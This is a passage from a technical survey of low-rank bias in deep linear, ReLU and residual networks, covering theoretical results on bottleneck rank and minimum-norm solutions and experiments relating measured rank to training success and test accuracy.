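Gradient flow does not reach this fit if the angle β between the inputs is strictly between 90 and 180 degrees. Timor and colleagues prove that if the flow starts from small enough weights and reaches zero loss, W has rank 2. For β = 120 degrees, the starting weights are small enough if each neuron's incoming weight vector has length below 0.43 and its outgoing weight vector has length below 0.5, so they need not be vanishingly small.

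The proof tracks which inputs activate each neuron. If a neuron is inactive on both inputs, its weights never move again, so it cannot help fit the data. In a rank-one fit, neuron 1 must end up active on x_1 only. After it switches off on x_2 for the last time, its incoming weight vector moves only along x_1. This vector must also grow, because the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have nearly equal norms and together must produce a target of length 1. Most of the final vector therefore comes from movement along x_1, and the same holds for neuron 2 and x_2. Since x_1 and x_2 do not point in opposite directions, the two final weight vectors cannot either.

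The solution need not be close to rank 1. If the output weights start at zero and the rows of W start in random directions, then with probability at least 2(β/360°)² (0.22 for β = 120°), the two rows end with comparable lengths and an angle well away from 0° and 180°. In these cases, each neuron starts active on a different input. As the starting weights shrink, the rows of W approach x_1 and x_2, so the stable rank of W approaches 2/(1 + |cos β|), which is close to 2 for nearly perpendicular inputs and close to 1 for nearly opposite ones.

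Timor and colleagues trained 288 such networks from weights of length 0.0001, with inputs about 90.6 degrees apart. Only 79 reached a loss below 0.0001 within three million steps. All 79 had rank 2, and none had a stable rank near 1. Many of the others could not have fit the data. A random neuron is inactive on both inputs about a quarter of the time, so about 43 percent of initializations have at least one neuron whose weights never change.

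The contrast with two-layer linear networks, where gradient flow often favors low-rank solutions, is less sharp than Timor and colleagues make it sound. A linear network that fits these two examples must have rank 2, since only a rank-2 matrix maps two independent inputs to two independent targets. Gradient flow on linear networks also misses low-rank fits in some matrix completion problems, such as the one with visible diagonal entries 2 and 1.

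The sum of squared weights is 4 when the rows follow the inputs, but at least 4/sin(β/2) in the rank-one fit, where the rows are opposite. For β = 120 degrees, that bound is 4.62. Weak weight decay would therefore also rule out the rank-one fit at L = 2, and the penalty favors low rank only with more layers.

### Solutions of minimum norm in deep ReLU networks

Suppose a ReLU network of depth K fits the data, and each of its layers has Frobenius norm at most B. Timor and colleagues ask what this implies for the minimum-norm fit at a greater depth L. For the square loss they assume one output, nonnegative targets, and at least one example with input length at most 1 and target at least 1. They prove that the ratio of largest singular value to Frobenius norm, averaged over the L layers, is at least

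B^(−K/L).

This tends to 1 as L grows, whatever the widths and whatever the ranks in the shallow network.

The proof pads the shallow network with one-neuron layers, which can pass its output along unchanged because that output is a single nonnegative number. It appends L − K such layers, each with weight B^(K/L), and divides each original layer by B^((L−K)/L) to compensate. The padded network computes the same outputs, and every layer has norm at most B^(K/L). The minimum-norm network has a total norm no larger than the padded network's, and its layers have equal norms, because otherwise rescaling two of them would reduce the total. Each of its layers therefore has norm at most B^(K/L).

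The input has length at most 1 and produces an output of at least 1, and a ReLU never lengthens a vector. The product of the layers' largest singular values is therefore at least 1, and by the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality their average is too. Dividing this average by the layers' common norm gives the bound.

In binary classification the outputs have both signs, and a single ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number, so the padding needs two neurons per layer, one for the positive part and one for the negative part. This multiplies the norm of each thin layer by √2. For the margin problem, the limit of the bound is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71, which corresponds to a stable rank of 2. These networks have no biases; if they did, one neuron per layer would be enough, because adding a large enough constant would keep the number positive.

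The table gives the guaranteed average ratio when K = 2 and B = 10.

| Depth L | Square loss, nonnegative targets | Margin problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.456 |
| 50 | 0.912 | 0.647 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.677 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.704 |

Because these are averages, individual layers can have higher rank. At L = 100, the square-loss bound allows nine layers with a stable rank of 4 if the rest have rank 1.

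Both theorems describe global optima, which training with weight decay or on an exponential-tailed loss may not reach. Under the square loss without weight decay, gradient flow has no known tendency to minimize the norm of a ReLU network's weights. Applying these theorems to trained networks is therefore conjectural.

### Two ranks for nonlinear functions

Nearly rank-one layers do not by themselves describe the function that a ReLU network computes. Jacot studies the function directly, through the limit of R_L(f)/L as the depth goes to infinity. For a linear map and a linear network, this limit is the rank of the matrix. For ReLU networks with biases, Jacot proves that it lies between two ranks, both defined for functions made of finitely many linear pieces on a bounded region:

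- The Jacobian rank is the largest rank of the matrix of partial derivatives of f at any point where f is differentiable.
- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f = h∘g, where g maps the inputs to k numbers and h maps those numbers to the outputs.

For the lower bound, take a point where f is differentiable. Around it, each ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, so the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with some rows set to zero. Deleting rows cannot increase a norm, so R_L(f) is at least the cost of the Jacobian in a linear network. Hence

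R_L(f)/L ≥ σ_1^(2/L) + σ_2^(2/L) + ⋯,

where the σ_i are the Jacobian's singular values. The right-hand side tends to the Jacobian's rank.

For the upper bound, let the first few layers compute g and the last few compute h. The layers in between only have to copy k numbers. Once the numbers are shifted to be positive, each of these layers can copy them with a k by k identity matrix, which adds k to the representation cost. The total is kL plus a constant, so dividing by L gives k in the limit.

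The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank agree for any linear map, even with a continuous, invertible, piecewise linear change of coordinates before and after it, but they can differ for other functions. In an example adapted from Jacot, f takes two numbers, keeps their signs, and replaces both absolute values with the smaller of the two. Its outputs form an X in the plane. Within each linear piece, the output moves along a line, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The bottleneck rank is 2 because f leaves every point of the X where it is, and no continuous map can flatten an X onto a line without making some points coincide. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

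Neither the Jacobian rank nor the bottleneck rank counts the input directions on which a function depends. Both equal 1 for every nonconstant function with a single output, because the output is one number. The function [x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+ varies along two directions, so its representation cost divided by L tends to 2 when the added layers are linear and come before a single ReLU layer. The limit is 1 when a ReLU follows every hidden layer. This agrees with the experiment in which networks with added linear layers identified the few relevant directions but networks with added ReLU layers did not.

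### When depth underestimates the rank

A linear map of too low a rank usually cannot fit the data, but a nonlinear function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite data set with distinct inputs, by first projecting them onto a line. Jacot concludes that at any global minimum of the square loss with weight decay, for large enough L,

R_L(f)/L ≤ 1 + C_N/L,

where C_N depends on the N training examples. Together with the lower bound, this limits the Jacobian's second singular value at every point to ((1 + C_N/L)/2)^(L/2). If C_N = 100, for example, the limit is 1 at L = 100 and about 10^(−6) at L = 150. Jacot also proves that some hidden layer represents the data with nearly rank 1: the ratio of its second singular value to its first is of order L^(−1/4).

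If the true function has rank k > 1, this is too low. More data makes the error less likely. The image of a rank-one fit is a curve through all the targets. When N targets fill a k-dimensional region, the shortest such curve has a length of order N^(1−1/k), so the function must be very steep somewhere. With high probability, the cost of a rank-one fit divided by L is then at least a constant times

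N^((2/L)(1−1/k)).

The true function has a representation cost of at most kL plus a constant that does not depend on N. If the multiplying constant is 1 and the additive constant is negligible, then for k = 2 the true function has a lower representation cost than any rank-one fit once N exceeds 2^L. This condition allows about 10 layers for a thousand examples and 20 for a million, with one more layer for each doubling of the data. The actual constants depend on the function, but the safe range of depths grows only logarithmically with the number of examples.

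Jacot did not see gradient descent underestimate the rank in practice, even in very deep networks, and suggests that training stops at local minima instead. In one run, a 13-layer network learned a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs from 500 examples, and its middle layers represented the data with approximate rank 4.

For classification, low bottleneck rank affects the shape of the class regions. A deep linear network needs rank 2 to separate three classes, but a ReLU network can place any number of classes along a line. When it does, no three class regions meet at a point. In Jacot's experiments with four classes in the plane, three regions met at a point at L = 2 but not at L = 9, with or without weight decay.

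### The correction at finite depth

The following year, Jacot, in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, added the next term of the expansion:

R_L(f) ≈ L·R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f).

Here R⁽⁰⁾ is the limiting rank, and R⁽¹⁾ measures how irregular the function is. Wherever the Jacobian's rank equals R⁽⁰⁾, R⁽¹⁾ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values. For a linear network, R⁽¹⁾ equals this lower bound. R⁽¹⁾ helps choose among functions of equal rank and penalizes steep low-rank fits.

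Jacot also proves that near-optimal networks have the structure used in the upper bound. If the squared weights sum to at most kL + c and the Jacobian has rank k at some point, then most weight matrices are close to matrices with k singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The squared distances over all layers sum to at most c minus twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values. If that bound is 10 and L = 100, at least half the layers lie within a squared distance of 0.2.

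In experiments on synthetic data of true rank 2, the rank of the middle layer fell in steps from 3 to 0 as the depth L increased. Within each step, the sum of squared weights grew linearly with depth, with slope equal to the rank: 3L + 32, 2L + 34 and L + 25. Beyond 25 layers, the weights collapsed to zero during training. Networks with rank below 2 did not fit the data. Networks with rank above 2 were common, and the fitted lines suggest that they were local minima, because a rank-2 solution would have had a smaller sum of squared weights at any depth above 2.

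### Residual networks of infinite depth

The bottleneck argument depends on the weight norm needed to copy k numbers through many layers. Residual networks need none for this, because their shortcuts copy everything. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) shows that the bias toward low rank can still survive in these networks because of the linear layers at the two ends, which map the input into the hidden space and the hidden space to the output.

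The linear case has an exact formula. Let A = W_u (I + M_1) ⋯ (I + M_L) W_e, where each M_i is a product of two trained matrices. The cost is half the sum of squared weights, with the weights inside the blocks multiplied by a factor λ. Suppose the end layers contribute a factor σe^(−α) to a singular value σ, and the blocks amplify it by e^α. As L goes to infinity, the end layers cost σe^(−α) and the blocks cost λα. The best choice of α gives a total of

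σ if σ ≤ λ, and λ(1 + ln(σ/λ)) if σ > λ.

Boix-Adsera proves that the cost of A is the sum of these terms over its singular values. For large λ, this cost is the nuclear norm. As λ tends to zero, the cost divided by λ ln(1/λ) tends to the rank.

| λ | Cost of diag(1, 1), rank 2 | Cost of diag(2, 0), rank 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.65 |
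| 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.063 | 1.78 |

Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes all weights equally, corresponds to λ = 1. It favors low rank only mildly for maps of moderate size, and not at all when all singular values are below 1. Large maps behave as if λ were small, because multiplying a matrix by c has the same effect on the comparison as dividing λ by c.

For ReLU residual networks, Boix-Adsera proves a counterpart of Jacot's theorem. If L goes to infinity first and λ then goes to zero, the cost divided by λ ln(1/λ) lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. When λ is small, weights in the end layers add heavily to the cost, so the minimum-cost network shrinks them and amplifies the signal in the blocks between. Amplifying k numbers by a factor of 1/λ adds about kλ ln(1/λ) to the cost, and this term replaces the cost of copying. The theorem applies to minimum-norm weights in this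 limit, and Boix-Adsera notes that training may not find them.

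## Measured ranks in trained networks and their relation to test error

Training may not reach minimum-norm solutions, so the ranks of trained nonlinear networks have to be determined mainly by experiment. In an early systematic set of measurements (2021; journal version 2023), Huh and colleagues found that deeper networks learn features of lower effective rank, and that extra linear layers often improve test accuracy. In 2026, Garrod and colleagues also found that rank falls with depth, but in their image classifiers lower rank tended to go with worse test accuracy.

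### How Huh and colleagues measured rank

Huh and colleagues took each network's feature vectors for test examples from just before the final linear layer. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors, arranged the values in a Gram matrix, and calculated the entropy of its normalized singular values.

Computing the effective rank from the Gram matrix lowers it, because the singular values of the Gram matrix are the squares of those of the normalized features. Features with singular values 8, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.89, but their Gram matrix has singular values 64, 1 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.17. These measurements are therefore better for comparing networks than for counting the dimensions they use.

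The main experiments used linear networks whose input, hidden and output layers all had width 32, so networks of every depth could express the same maps. Among networks that fit the training data exactly, the deeper ones had lower effective rank. The pattern also held for six nonlinear activations and for several optimizers, including an evolutionary search that uses no gradients.

### Random weights and trained weights

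Huh and colleagues conjecture that deeper networks find low-rank solutions because more of their weight space corresponds to low-rank features. For linear networks, they prove a related statement about random weights. If every layer is square with independent Gaussian entries, then in the limit of infinite width the effective rank of the product falls as layers are added. The proof uses the known distribution of the product's singular values. The same distribution gives the size of the effect:

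| Random layers multiplied | Effective rank as a share of the width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.19 |

The exact rank stays full with probability 1 at any finite width. The theorem also doesn't describe training, since it covers all random weights and not just those that fit some data.

Huh and colleagues ran two experiments on how the low rank of random deep networks relates to that of trained ones. In the first, they drew 100,000 random networks at each depth and kept the one with the lowest loss. Its rank also fell with depth, although this network did not fit the data exactly. In the second, they started shallower networks from end-to-end matrices with the same distribution as those of a random 32-layer network. The shallower networks still ended at higher rank, so a low-rank start cannot fully explain the low rank of trained deep networks.

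Jacot and colleagues found almost full rank after training from large initial weights and low rank after training from small ones. The volume argument does not explain this difference, because multiplying all the weights of a linear network by a constant leaves its effective rank unchanged. The growth equation for gradient flow does explain it, but does not cover gradient-free search, so both mechanisms may contribute.

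Some of the low ranks measured in very deep networks may be due to poor fits. When the target had rank 24, the deepest linear networks never reached zero training loss, even after an extensive search over training settings. Huh and colleagues attribute this to the low-rank bias but acknowledge that a better optimizer might succeed.

### Extra linear layers and accuracy

In the linear experiments, whether depth helped depended on the rank of the target. Huh and colleagues trained networks on targets of rank 4, 16 and 30. Test error fell with depth for the rank-4 target and rose with depth for the rank-30 target. Label noise favored deeper networks, even with a target of rank 24. Shallow networks fit the fixed noise in the training labels perfectly, while deeper ones could not and had lower test error.

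They then applied the idea to image classification, using a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers. They replaced each layer with a product of linear layers, which doesn't let the network represent any new functions. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes.

| Linear factors per layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
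|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 | 88.0 | 61.5 |

These figures are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic for all the networks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, two factors per layer added 1.8 percentage points to the accuracy of the 8-layer AlexNet, 0.9 to that of a 10-layer residual network and 0.4 to that of an 18-layer one. With 34 or more layers, the expanded networks did worse than the originals.

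Whether lower rank caused the gains is less certain. When Huh and colleagues penalized the effective rank directly on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Penalizing the nuclear norm added 1.1 points, while using two linear factors per layer added 4.2. Arora, Cohen and Hazan showed that extra linear layers also change the speed and path of training, which may account for some of the improvement.

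### Lower rank and worse accuracy in ResNet-20

Garrod and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, replacing its final classifier with a head of fully connected layers separated by ReLUs. They varied the head's depth from 1 to 8 layers at width 50, and its width from 50 to 200 at 3 layers. They trained five models at each setting, without weight decay, for 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. All the models reached almost 100 percent training accuracy early on.

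For each model, they averaged the logits over the examples of each class and computed the effective rank of the resulting 10 by 10 matrix. The effective rank was about 9 with a one-layer head, which is the value for neural collapse. It fell as the head grew deeper, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and it generally rose with width. The trends with depth and width both match their multiclass theory.

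Among 45 MNIST models, those with lower effective rank tended to have worse test accuracy. Garrod and colleagues attribute this to low-rank solutions separating the classes less, relative to the size of their logits. But an untrained network can have high effective rank and still classify poorly.

The comparison also mixes the effects of rank and architecture, because the models' heads differ in depth and width. A deeper head could hurt accuracy for other reasons and lower the rank as a side effect. Comparing models with the same architecture but different final ranks would separate the two effects.

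### Why the results disagree

The rank of the target is the best-supported explanation. In the linear experiments of Huh and colleagues, changing only the target's rank reversed the effect of depth on test error. This explanation also fits matrix completion and the multi-index targets of Parkinson and colleagues, where the true map has low rank and depth helps once there are enough examples. By contrast, separating ten equally distinct classes as widely as possible requires rank 9, so a bias toward lower rank works against that separation.

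That does not explain why extra linear layers helped on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. Where the rank is measured matters here. In Huh and colleagues' network, each example has 256 features, which can vary in many directions unrelated to its class. Their effective rank can fall a long way, toward about 10, as this noise shrinks, without bringing the classes closer together. Garrod and colleagues measured class-averaged logits, which contain no variation within classes and have an effective rank that starts near 9. Any further fall must bring some classes closer together relative to the size of the logits.

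The effective rank of the features also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on the angles between them as well as the number of dimensions they span. The features in the convolutional network follow a ReLU, so they are nonnegative and often share a large common component. Suppose each of ten classes has collapsed to its own feature vector. If these vectors are perpendicular, the Gram matrix has an effective rank of 10. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the effective rank is only 5.3, although the vectors still span ten dimensions.

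Under the square loss, a linear network whose rank is too low for its target has a high training error. Under cross-entropy, a network can classify all its training examples correctly at rank 2, and the harm from too low a rank appears only in the test error. But the type of task does not determine whether depth helps, since extra linear layers also improved classification accuracy.

There is little evidence that the number of classes matters. Using four factors per layer raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on CIFAR-100, but the original network made many more errors on CIFAR-100. The share of errors removed was similar, at 16 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15 percent on CIFAR-100. Neither group varied the number of classes while keeping the images the same.

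The studies also differ in how long they trained their networks. Huh and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 180 passes through the data and reported the best accuracy reached during training. Garrod and colleagues continued for thousands of passes after the networks had fit the data, so the bias of cross-entropy toward larger logits had much more time to take effect.

### A generalization bound that counts rank

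Ledent and colleagues extend their bound for linear classifiers to networks with nonlinear layers. Bounds based on counting parameters charge a layer with w inputs and v outputs for all its wv weights. If the layer has rank r, the new bound replaces wv with

(w + v) r.

This is roughly the number of weights in a product of a v by r matrix and an r by w matrix. The bound improves when r is below wv/(w + v), which is half the width for a square layer. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer of rank 50 counts as 100,000 parameters instead of a million.

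Trained layers rarely have low exact rank, so the full bound replaces r with a softer quantity,

S_p = (σ_1/σ_1)^p + (σ_2/σ_1)^p + ⋯.

At p = 0 this is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the stable rank. To prove the bound, Ledent and colleagues split each weight matrix at a threshold. Few singular values can lie above it, so that part has low rank and they count its parameters. The rest has small entries overall, and they bound its effect through its norm. With the best threshold, and leaving out logarithms and factors for the depth and the loss, the layer contributes

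N^(2p/(p+2)) · S_p^(2/(p+2)) · (w + v)^(1 + p/(p+2)),

where N is the largest input length times the product of all the layers' largest singular values. The gap between test and training loss is then at most proportional to the square root of the total contribution divided by the number of examples.

The best p depends on N. The table applies the formula to a 1,000 by 1,000 layer in which each singular value is half the previous one, so the layer has full rank but very few large singular values.

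| p | S_p | Contribution if N = 1 | Contribution if N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 38,000 | 141,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 24,000 | 6,100,000 |

At p = 0 the contribution is twice the actual number of weights, because the tiny singular values count in full. A larger p discounts them but makes the bound more sensitive to the network's norms. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose the best value for each layer after training.

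Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that, for large networks, the bound is still too loose to guarantee anything useful without further optimization. It also requires the weight matrices to have low rank, whereas much of the evidence concerns features. The bound does not conflict with the ResNet-20 results, because those concern the rank of the logits and because an upper bound can fall while the test error rises.

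### Rank during training

In their CIFAR-100 runs, Huh and colleagues found that the effective rank of the weights fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, with or without extra linear layers. They called this unexpected and said existing theory did not explain it. Chou and colleagues had proved a similar fall and rise for deep linear networks that start from a small multiple of the identity, but a convolutional network is far from meeting their assumptions.

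Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tracked rank in 4,084 networks trained on synthetic regression problems. Each network had 64 inputs and outputs and learned a linear map of rank 1 to 64 from 32 examples. At intervals during training, they computed the stable and effective rank of every layer's activations and recorded the lowest value in the network. They then grouped the runs by how this value changed over training and counted a run as successful if its training loss fell below 0.001.

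| Path of the lowest stable rank | Share of runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 throughout | 42.8% | 35.1% |
| Fell to 1.5 or below, then recovered | 4.6% | 82.9% |
| Stayed low, but with effective rank above 1.5 | 25.6% | 41.0% |
| Stuck near rank 1 | 27.1% | 0.9% |

Most networks in the last group were already near rank 1 at the first measurement. This was more common in deeper networks and less common in those with residual connections. It fits the finding that deep random networks have low-rank features, but in these networks the low rank accompanied a failure to train rather than a simple solution.

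The other differences are harder to interpret. Recovery was strongly associated with success even after Gowda and Mittal adjusted for architecture, optimizer, activation, depth and target rank. But they define the paths partly by the final measurement, so recovery may result from successful training. The shares also depend on the mix of networks. Without the additional runs on residual networks, about 42 percent were stuck near rank 1. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the link between rank and successful training varied with the configuration. The success rates in the table do not measure test error.

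The changes that training makes to the weights can have low rank even when the weights do not. In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) study networks with many more inputs than outputs. They prove a result for two-layer networks with a fixed output layer, a smooth activation, whitened inputs and the square loss. Using the initial weights and the first gradient, they rotate the coordinates of the first layer and identify a small block of its weights, then bound how much each training step can change the rest. With K outputs and a hidden layer as wide as the input, the block is 2K by 2K. For 32 inputs and 4 outputs, it holds 64 of the layer's 1,024 weights.

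In experiments under the theorem's assumptions, almost all of the change happened inside this block. In deeper networks with 32 inputs and 4 outputs, most of the first layer's singular values stayed closer to their starting values with smooth activations than with ReLUs.

The initial scale determines whether the trained weights look low-rank. Suppose all 32 singular values of a layer start at ε, and training raises 8 of them to 1. The exact rank stays 32, but the stable rank becomes 8 + 24ε², which is about 8 if ε = 0.01 and 14 if ε = 0.5. The change in the weights has rank 8 for either value of ε.

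Xu and colleagues also trained networks with low-rank weights from the start. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, these networks classified almost as accurately as full ones, provided they were initialized in the subspaces where the full networks do most of their learning.
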